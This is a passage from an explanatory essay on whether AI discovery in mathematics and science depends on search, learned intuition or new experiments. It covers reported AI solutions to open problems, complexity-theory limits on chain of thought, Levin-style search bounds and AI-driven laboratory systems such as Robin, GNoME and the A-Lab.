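which means that repeatedly applying T to any nonzero vector v, and combining the results, gets arbitrarily close to every vector in the space H. A program can't test this for infinitely many vectors, and passing for many of them gives little indication that T will pass for all. A useful candidate therefore has to come with a proof.

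*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) attributes the result to an internal Claude research model. Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed it, and improved the presentation. The counterexample is built from many small shifting blocks, and its Lean version passed three separate checkers. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in some Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles, so Claude may have had useful examples to adapt.

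Five pages are also poor evidence that the search was short, because they could have come from a single attempt or from the only success among thousands of attempts.

### How many problems the models tried

The famous results are a selection from a much larger number of attempts. OpenAI's October release is unusually informative because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The company organized the results into 372 groups.

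Within days of the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined it in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI classifies 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved. The model solved special cases of another 27%. At the time of their analysis, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, and 14 others had needed repairs.

The rates differ widely between lists:

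| Problems | Tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, Lean-based search | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's October list, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October list, all results | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| Open Millennium problems, OpenAI's September run | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Second set of First Proof problems, best model | 10 | 6 or 7 | 60–70% |

The last row comes from *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), which describes a June test of research-level mathematics. The model in that test was older than OpenAI's October model but had a much higher rate, so the difference must mostly reflect which problems each model was given. The rates in the table therefore can't be used to rank the systems.

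Running a model over a long list of problems is a search over questions. It finds problems that suit the model, including some that people neglected or approached in the wrong way. A company that wants impressive results can pick whichever problems the model solves, but a scientist may need the answer to one particular question. If that question resembles those on OpenAI's list, 6% is a better starting estimate of the chance of a full solution than one based on the headlines.

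Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000, but the disclosed total also includes failed attempts. If those cost about as much as successful ones, the whole list cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The upper end is comparable to the cost of the Navier–Stokes run.

Only 78 of the 372 results on the October list (21%) are counterexamples, which is also evidence against the idea that AI succeeds mostly by searching for counterexamples. The most famous results give a misleading impression because unit distance, Navier–Stokes and the invariant subspace problem were all disproofs by construction.

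### Was the search needed, or only used?

Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. So hundreds of open problems didn't need thousands of cooperating agents. But with that much computation, an agent could still search extensively within its chain of thought, and OpenAI published summaries of the reasoning for only ten results, so we can't tell from the release how much each agent searched.

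The quasi-Riemann proof is an exception. OpenAI has said that it didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of computation. This is plausible and, like the Navier–Stokes case, suggests that the hardest problems required larger runs. But OpenAI may simply have used more computation on the problems it cared about most.

The number of agents in a successful run is weak evidence of how many were needed. If 10,000 agents work independently and each solves the problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success under the pass@k formula is about 63% when p is one in 10,000, 99.995% when p is one in 1,000, and practically 100% when p is one in two. A successful run could therefore involve a problem that almost any of the agents could have solved alone or one that needed nearly all of them.

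The 88 hours are better evidence that Navier–Stokes needed a long effort. Groups of agents had the problem from the beginning, so if single agents could often have solved it in three hours, one would probably have done so on the first day. A few hours of independent work apparently weren't enough, at least for the model as it was on September 1.

That still doesn't show which part of the longer effort mattered. During those 88 hours the agents got the Euler solution, insights from other groups and a better model, and OpenAI assigned many more agents to the problem. If the better model was decisive, learned intuition contributed more to the success than the size of the run suggests. If the shared insights were decisive, the agents were building on partial progress, as AlphaEvolve does with programs.

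A fair test would give the final model the original problem without the Euler solution or any advice. It would compare one agent working for a long time, many agents working separately, and many agents exchanging messages. OpenAI measured how its unit distance success rate changed with computation, but its account of Navier–Stokes includes no comparable experiment. Such a test would be difficult to run with future models because their training data will probably include the answer.

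People can also replace part of the search. Alpöge and Buckmaster obtained their August result with far fewer than 10,000 agents, although they took most of a year and proved a different version of the Euler result. Proving the Riemann hypothesis may not have required AI. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement and, according to Williams, wrote it without AI.

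Shorter proofs found after a discovery don't settle whether it required search either. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians, mostly with help from AI, simplified OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got it down to three pages. That length doesn't show that a good first guess could have produced the proof, because Barreto was refining a version by Ben Green of Oxford, who had worked from OpenAI's proof in conversations with the company's Astra model. Barreto and Green knew that the statement was true and which method would prove it. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, had spent decades trying without that knowledge.

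## Does the theory of computation show that some questions require search?

OpenAI used a large search to solve Navier–Stokes, but a successful run can't prove that nothing shorter would have worked. A proof that search is necessary would have to come from the theory of computation. The usual argument has two sound premises, but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. The premises are that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, and that a forward pass has a fixed number of steps. The conclusion is that some questions must be too hard for any forward pass, and that a system can answer them only by trying candidates until one passes the check.

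### P versus NP

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the question. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, such as its square. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Deciding whether a number has a factor below some limit is in NP, because one division checks a proposed factor. So is deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n lines in a standard logical system, because a program can check a proof line by line.

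Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains any other problems, and it is still open. Most computer scientists expect that it does. If so, no program can solve the hardest problems in NP, including the one about short proofs, in polynomial time on every input.

The limit wouldn't directly favor search over prediction, because it would also apply to programs that search. The advantage of search is that it can continue as long as the budget allows, whereas a forward pass must stop after its last layer.

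### What fits in one forward pass

The limits on a single forward pass are much tighter. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on every position in the text at once, so a longer question makes the computation wider but no deeper. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve these problems using gates that can count their inputs. Under standard conjectures, TC⁰ excludes some simple tasks, such as deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another.

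A chain of thought adds depth, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for a question of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not the path problem |
| About n | Also any task that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do |
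| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

In this construction, the transformer writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The construction assumes an idealized form of attention and a slight change to the usual layers. It shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

The limit in the last row also applies to chains of thought. If P and NP differ, no chain of polynomial length is enough to solve the hardest problems in NP.

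### Steps without candidates

Some problems, such as multiplying two 30-digit numbers, need many steps but no search. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an object has 60 possible orientations. Given a list of n rotations, the task is to name the object's final orientation. The obvious method is to apply the rotations one at a time and write down each result, which involves no guesses or rival answers. Yet if the list is long enough, a network of fixed depth can do no better than chance, again under a standard conjecture.

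The team trained small transformers on this problem. With a written chain, they answered correctly at every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When the team replaced the chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Networks that had never used a chain could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

Unlike a factorization, a bare answer to this problem is no easier to check than to find, because the checker also has to work through the rotations.

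A network can also compare candidates without taking many sequential steps. Pfau and colleagues trained a model to write meaningless dots, which it used to test many combinations of numbers in parallel. They point out that such dots allow more calculations at once but don't add sequential steps. If a network has too few sequential steps to answer a question, it therefore needs to compute for longer, but only sometimes needs to search.

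The same caution applies to experiments on real reasoning models. Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 82 percentage points lower on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition when He and colleagues replaced its chain of thought with filler. The model clearly needed its chain of thought, but it may have used it for something other than search.

### Worst cases and single questions

P versus NP is about the worst cases in an infinite family of questions, and the questions people ask may be much easier. In simplified models of protein folding, for example, finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. But evolution has favored proteins that fold reliably, and AlphaFold only has to predict the shapes of those.

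He and colleagues make this distinction precise by defining the *ceiling* of a task as the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on the questions as they occur in practice. The ceiling can be near 100% even if no such circuit can solve every case. For long lists of rotations, the ceiling is no better than chance. For competition mathematics it is unknown, and for research mathematics nobody has defined the distribution of questions.

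Complexity theory is even less informative about a single open question. It doesn't prove, for instance, that settling the Riemann hypothesis requires search. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, so no theorem about growth rates can rule out a correct answer in one step. The difficulty is choosing the right program before anyone knows the answer, and having a reason to believe it. Other results can, however, quantify how much search a given amount of intuition saves.

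### A proof with 40 steps

Suppose a proof takes 40 steps, and a policy picks each one correctly with probability p. As in Baba and colleagues' calculation, a whole attempt succeeds only if every step is right, whereas a system that can check each step keeps the correct ones. The average numbers of tries are

$$N_{\text{whole}} = \frac{1}{p^{40}}, \qquad N_{\text{steps}} = \frac{40}{p}.$$

| Chance of picking the right step | Whole proofs needed | Single steps needed, with checks |
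|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 trillion | 80 |

Each proof has 40 steps, so 68 whole attempts at p = 0.9 take about 2,700 steps, compared with 44 when each step is checked. At p = 0.99, the totals are 60 and 40. A step checker therefore saves little work when the policy is very good, and a perfect step checker makes even a poor policy good enough. Without step checking, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the number of whole attempts by a factor of 16 billion.

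Real step checkers are weaker than the one in this example, since Lean doesn't check whether a valid step leads toward a proof, and AlphaProof's estimate of the remaining distance can be wrong. In real proofs, p also varies between steps. Suppose 39 of the steps are routine, with p = 0.99, and the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the remaining one. The system would then need about 1.5 million attempts at the whole proof. Checking every step would reduce this only to about a million tries, nearly all at the unlikely step. If a proof depends on a single strange idea, checking the other steps saves little, and the system needs either a better policy or a great many tries.

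### Levin's search

The mathematician Leonid Levin showed in the 1970s that one program can search for solutions to any problem that has a checker. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. A program ℓ bits long gets a share of about 2^(−ℓ). Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the resulting bound as

$$T_U(x) \le 2^{\ell(A)}\, T_A(x),$$

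where A is the best program for the problem, ℓ(A) is its length, and T_A and T_U are the times that A and the universal search take on question x. The search needs no training at all, but it is hopelessly slow. If A is only 100 bits long, the factor is already about 10³⁰. If P turned out to equal NP, Levin's search would already find solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever they exist, and it could still be useless in practice for this reason.

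A learned policy can take the place of program length. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted Levin's idea to trees of steps. Their search always extends the partial solution n with the lowest value of d(n)/π(n), where d is the number of steps so far and π is the probability that the policy gives to that whole sequence. The number of partial solutions it expands before it succeeds is at most

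$$N \le \min_{n \,\in\, \text{solutions}} \frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)}.$$

Dividing by the probability alone would not work, because a search that always follows the most probable sequence can continue forever through highly probable steps and never try a less likely branch that contains the solution. Counting depth as well eventually forces the search to go back and try other branches.

For the 40-step proof with p = 0.9, the bound is about 2,700 expansions, about as many steps as 68 full attempts. A tree search can do better than its bound because it never repeats a sequence. If every step is a choice between two equally likely options and only one path works, Orseau and colleagues' analysis implies that tree search needs about 2 trillion expansions, while repeated sampling would take about 44 trillion steps. Sampling can be better when a problem has so many solutions that an attempt is likely to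 find one of them, even though each is unlikely.

*Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) proves that for any policy and any method that explores a tree from its root, some trees require nearly as much search as the bound allows. Extra information about which branches can succeed can lower the bound. In the paper's example, which has two equally likely choices at each of d steps, this information lowers it from (d+1)·2^(d+1) to d+1, or from about 90 trillion to 41 when there are 40 steps.

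According to *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023), the bound is tight enough to use as a loss function, so a program can train the policy directly to shorten the search. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same search to language models, with written reasoning steps as the branches and the model's probabilities as the policy.

Achille and Soatto express the value of learning in the same units. If h is the solution and D is the training data, the largest possible speed-up satisfies

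$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = I(h : D),$$

where I is the amount of information, in bits, that the data and the solution share. Each relevant bit can halve the search, so ten bits make it about a thousand times shorter. With unlimited time, a system could succeed by brute force and learn nothing. The theorem says little about any particular open question, because no program can compute I in general, and it covers only problems with a checker. But it does imply that a fast answer to a hard question must draw on information that the system already had.

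### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Timothy Gowers, writing in the paper by Alon and colleagues, proposes a similar way to measure how hard a proof is to find. He imagines giving an expert hints, coded as a string of k bits, until the expert can finish the proof in time t. The difficulty is then roughly

$$2^k + t.$$

The formula includes the first term because an expert with no hints could try all 2^k strings. Ten bits would mean about a thousand possibilities, and 40 bits about a trillion. Gowers concedes that the formula leaves out the time needed to explore the possible hints. In practice, an expert may work on a wrong hint for weeks before being able to tell that it is wrong.

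For the unit distance proof, he suggests these hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalize the best known construction.
3. Try a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, but keep the prime ideals bounded in size.

Common advice would have short codes, so the first hint, to look for a counterexample, might take one bit to distinguish it from "look for a proof". But Gowers thinks the hint gives more information than that, because experts were fairly sure the conjecture was true. He had thought about the problem a little himself and never considered trying to disprove it. In information theory, learning something you gave a probability of q gives you log₂(1/q) bits of information, so the hint would give about five bits to an expert who thought a counterexample had a 3% chance of existing.

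The third hint comes from Will Sawin, who thought it would help a lot but probably wouldn't reduce the rest to an exercise. Even so, Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short. He contrasts it with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, on how many different distances a set of points must have. That proof used several surprising ideas, so Gowers expects that an expert would have needed many more bits. He describes all this as wild speculation.

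The value of k depends on who gets the hints. OpenAI's internal model solved the unit distance problem about half the time when given the most computation, so by this measure it needed only about one bit of hints. Gowers's formula doesn't show whether training had already supplied most of what the hints contain or the model found it by searching in its chain of thought, which counts toward t.

### Measured exchange rates

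In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra training could replace computation at test time. The study used about 200 AlphaZero-style networks trained to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, training with ten times as much computation made up for a search about 15 times smaller. This held down to a search of a single position, so enough training could replace search completely on this board. But a 9 × 9 board is small enough for a conventional program to play perfectly, and the computation needed to train a perfect player grew sevenfold with each increase in board size.

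Jones was surprised that the rate was so even, because a search has to solve only one position while training has to cover all of them. This difference matters a great deal for open questions. Suppose training takes a million units of compute and each answer takes one. At Jones's rate, ten times the training adds nine million units and saves 14/15 of a unit per answer, so it reduces total compute only after about 9.6 million answers. A game-playing network may well have to choose that many moves, but a mathematician who wants one theorem would do much better to use the extra compute for search.

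Language models have shown similar rates. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations used about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million) as models trained with 10²⁵ (111,300) to reach the same score. (The post gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, which doesn't match its token counts.) The comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in more than training compute.

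Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, so extra thinking could make up for only part of a gap in training. The benefit of extra thinking also varied by task. On a test of scientific programming, the larger of two related models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one, but on a test of customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more.

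The rate for reinforcement learning may be much worse. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published charts that matching the effect of 100 times more test-time compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions this estimate because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis and the charts contain few points. It also notes that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope.

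A developer who knows that a model will make many attempts should train it differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and that generating k samples takes about 2Nk operations per token. Halving the model's size therefore allows twice as many samples for the same compute. Given fixed amounts of compute for training and sampling, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per weight. Roberts and colleagues trained such models and confirmed that they did better. However, all their models had under a billion weights, and the tasks were simple. They also measured success by pass@k, which is useful in practice only if something can pick out the right sample.

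### Training the results of a search into a network

A network trained on the results of searches, as AlphaProof's and Leela's were, may later need less search or none. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues studied plays at about master strength in a single pass, although the evidence for this comes from online games and matches between programs. After the team trained it further by having it play itself without search, its accuracy on positions with a forced checkmate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%.

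The improvement came from puzzles the original network had nearly solved. When it failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second-ranked move 71% of the time, and the extra training often raised that move to first. The training recovered no solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%, so it improved the ranking of plausible moves but did not help the network find unlikely ones. A search that tries unlikely moves could supply them as training examples.

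A network can't do some computations in one pass, whatever examples it is trained on. He and colleagues prove that, for a task like the rotation problem, no training method can compress the chain into a few tokens or a few hidden steps without losing accuracy on long inputs. A network can memorize the answers for particular lists of rotations, but it can't learn to give the right answer for every long list in so few steps.

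Factoring shows both the benefit and the difficulty on a small scale. *Searching for Primes* (2026) treats factoring as a game and trains a network to choose moves. On the smallest numbers, the network alone solved about 70% of cases, and with tree search it solved all five cases that the paper reports. For products such as 34,589 × 44,711, the network alone almost never succeeded.

Language models are getting better at answering without writing out their reasoning first. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested this on 43 benchmarks and compared the models with people. According to the abstract published by MATS, a research training program, GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person just over three minutes. That task length has doubled roughly every year for six years, and the study's median forecast is that it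 could exceed 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-5.5 already has stronger successors, so the current figure is probably higher. But even 25 minutes is far less than the months or years that mathematicians spend on an open problem.

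## When does a scientific question need new experiments or new concepts?

Training and search can partly replace each other, but neither can supply an observation that nobody has made. In 1849 the physician William Farr studied a cholera outbreak in London and found that deaths fell sharply with height above the Thames. Djajadikerta recounts in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Farr blamed bad air, which he thought collected in low places. But the low districts were also closest to the polluted river, so his figures also fitted the explanation that people caught cholera from their water. A network trained on Farr's records might have predicted very well which districts the next outbreak would hit, but it couldn't have shown which explanation was right, because both predicted the same deaths in the same places.

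Philosophers call it underdetermination when several hypotheses fit all the data. More computation on the same data gives no way to choose between them, except to prefer one that seems simpler or more natural.

### Choosing an experiment

Some new observations are much more useful than others, and a scientist can estimate how useful before making them. Let P(h) be the probability of each hypothesis h. The uncertainty about which one is true, in bits, is

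$$H(P) = -\sum_h P(h) \log_2 P(h),$$

which is 1 for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the average amount by which its outcome o will reduce this uncertainty:

$$\text{EIG}(e) = H\big(P(h)\big) - \sum_o P(o \mid e)\, H\big(P(h \mid o, e)\big).$$

Suppose that bad air and bad water are equally likely causes of cholera, and that a doctor can study one more district in the next outbreak. With some invented probabilities, the choice might look like this:

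| District | Chance of many deaths if air is the cause | Chance of many deaths if water is the cause | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-lying, with river water | 90% | 80% | 0.014 bits |
| Low-lying, with clean water | 90% | 10% | 0.531 bits |

In the district with clean water, many deaths would raise the probability of bad air from 50% to 90%, and few deaths would lower it to 10%. Either result would reduce the doctor's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits. In the district with river water, many deaths would raise the probability of bad air only to 53%. The doctor would need at least 37 districts like that to expect to learn as much as from the one with clean water. If many deaths were equally likely under both hypotheses, studying more of these districts would not help.

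John Snow, another London physician, found a useful comparison in the cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets, one from the polluted part of the Thames and the other from farther upstream. Deaths were several times as common in the houses with polluted water, although everyone breathed the same air.

Choosing an experiment this way is a search over experiments, and it requires predicting each experiment's outcome under each hypothesis. Automated laboratories have long treated this search as a separate step. *Representation of research hypotheses* describes Adam, a robot for biology research that forms hypotheses, selects experiments, runs them and interprets the results in a continuous cycle. Adam can start about 1,000 experiments a day. The formula compares only the hypotheses on the list, so it can't detect that the true explanation is missing.

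### From the literature to the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, consists of several language model agents that generate, criticize and revise hypotheses for a goal set by a scientist. The agents then compare the hypotheses in pairs, and each hypothesis gets an Elo rating based on its wins and losses. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cautions that such a tournament amounts to one model grading another. The tournament may identify the more plausible hypotheses, but it adds no evidence about which are true.

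That evidence came from laboratories. In a project on acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, the co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat it. Scientists chose some of these to test, and they inhibited tumor activity in leukemia cells. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a project on liver scarring in which the geneticist Gary Peltz asked the co-scientist for three candidates and picked two himself because they were prominent in the literature on the disease. Neither of his picks helped in tests on human liver cells, while drugs based on the co-scientist's suggestions reduced scarring. Five candidates are far too few to show that the system is generally better than a geneticist at choosing candidates.

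Another test needed no new laboratory work because researchers already had the answer. Since 2015 they had been studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses to enter different hosts, but had not yet published the full explanation when the co-scientist proposed it in 2024. Because they had published part of it, the co-scientist had a shorter step left to make than the years of work suggest. Still, the literature was enough to suggest the hypothesis, which the team's experiments had confirmed.

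Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyzes the results and uses them to decide what to test next. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might be involved. It chose to look for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested a way to measure this in the laboratory. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 candidate drugs, which a language model ranked.

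The researchers tested the top five. Robin analyzed the results and picked out Y-27632, a chemical that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and a second set of drugs, ten of which the researchers tested. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while people who analyzed the same data got 1.75-fold. The drug worked in this test by either analysis, but the different estimates show that an experiment's result also depends on how someone interprets the measurements.

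Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, credit Robin with all the hypotheses, choices of experiment and data analyses. That slightly understates the human share. People chose the disease and carried out every experiment. They also replaced the eye-cell fragments Robin had proposed with fluorescent beads, because the beads were available. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis relied heavily on prompts written by experts.

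The idea's originality is also debatable. One paper in Robin's literature search had already shown that Y-27632 helps some of these cells clear debris. But The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease. The team doesn't consider the result a "move-37" moment, meaning a bold leap like the famous move by DeepMind's Go program. *Nature* published papers on both Robin and the co-scientist in May 2026, and Nature Asia reports that both teams expect a scientist always to be involved.

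### Getting more from existing data

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which works without a laboratory. A language model rewrites a scientific program to raise its score, and a tree search decides which versions to develop further. On 16 data science competitions, ERA did substantially better than the best of 1,000 independent calls to the model. Tree search probably helped because the score improved in jumps, each building on earlier ones.

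One of ERA's tasks was to combine measurements of gene activity from different laboratories without confusing technical differences with biological ones. The team ran ERA with 87 different starting ideas, and 40 of the resulting methods beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the top published method. Part of its advantage came from joining two existing methods, which ERA first did on attempt 429.

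ERA also wrote programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. In a test on the 2024–25 season, its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines many teams' models. The test was retrospective, but ERA chose each model using only data from before the forecast period.

For these tasks, people supplied the data, the score and often the research ideas. ERA's results show that scientists hadn't extracted everything useful from data they already had. But a program that better predicted Farr's death counts still wouldn't have shown whether cholera spread through air or water.

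### Two million crystals

Predicting new materials is easier than finding out whether the predictions are right. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented GNoME, a system for discovering stable crystals, which are crystals that can't lower their energy by breaking up into other materials. GNoME generates candidate crystals and estimates their energies with neural networks. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checks the promising ones, and the networks train on the results. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) reports that this method found more than 2.2 million new stable materials.

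The calculation checks only part of what chemists want to know. It takes hours and gives only an approximate indication of stability, while trying to make the material can take months (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026). *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were new, credible and useful at the same time. Djajadikerta adds that most of the candidates came from substituting elements in known types of structure.

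Some of GNoME's predictions have proved correct. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) matched 17 predicted structures to materials that chemists had recently made. It also used a separate model to pick out the GNoME structures that chemists could probably make. Of those with four elements, 81% contained at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element materials that chemists had already made. GNoME may have found a neglected group of materials, or its predictions may be less reliable where there are fewer examples. Chemists can find out which only by trying to make the materials.

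The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was built to try to make materials that existed only as predictions. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray pattern of each product guided the next attempt. The team originally reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days.

Other chemists, led by Josh Leeman, objected in 2024 that many of the products were probably known materials. In the predicted crystals, different metals occupied separate positions, while in the known ones the metals were mixed at random. The two can give similar X-ray patterns, so the A-Lab also faced underdetermination. A correction published in 2026 reexamined 40 of the reported successes, upheld 36 and marked four as inconclusive. It also limited the claim of novelty to materials that were new to the prediction platform. The corrected total is 36 of 57 targets,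 or 63%. This is still a good result for a robot, but establishing it took more than two years and a good deal of human expertise.

Sometimes the missing evidence already exists but nobody has published it, because journals prefer successful results. In a 2016 study that Bisht and colleagues describe, a model trained on unpublished failed reactions chose conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did.

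### Is judgment about experiments a learned intuition?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how many experiments a researcher needs on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model under test could only describe experiments and draw conclusions. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each run had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and their best attempt at each problem became the standard for comparison.

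The main measure is

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach it}}.$$

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average and the experts' cost $9,123. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, so most of the recent progress has been in reaching good results sooner.

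Part of this skill is prediction, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. The task is similar to predicting published results, except that the models also saw the results of earlier experiments in the same project.

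Claude Opus 5.0 also used its experiments more efficiently when it reasoned for longer. In one version, it had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it stop an experiment early. In this version, it was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement.

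A test by Anthropic also suggests that quick judgments aren't enough. Anthropic asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 48% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, which is about chance, and 60% at its highest. Other human researchers are estimated to agree with them 77% of the time.

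So judgment about experiments, like judgment about proofs, seems to combine learned expectations, which supply candidates, with written reasoning, which compares them. This judgment reduces the number of experiments needed, but some are still necessary. The models were also clearly weak at interpreting results. The best human participants began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake chance for progress.

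Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and gave the models a reliable score, help that scientists often lack. When they withheld the score on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but the drop makes sense, since the model first had to work out how to measure success.

### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, believed that scientific discovery needs no special faculty. In his view it is ordinary problem solving, a search through possible hypotheses guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb. In the 1970s and 1980s he and Pat Langley, with other colleagues, tested this idea with a program called BACON. It looks for laws in tables of numbers using rules like these:

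1. If a quantity is constant, report it as a law.
2. If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
3. If one rises as the other falls, multiply them.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to go around, P. With D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years, BACON's rules lead to the law in three steps:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
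|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these too and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law.

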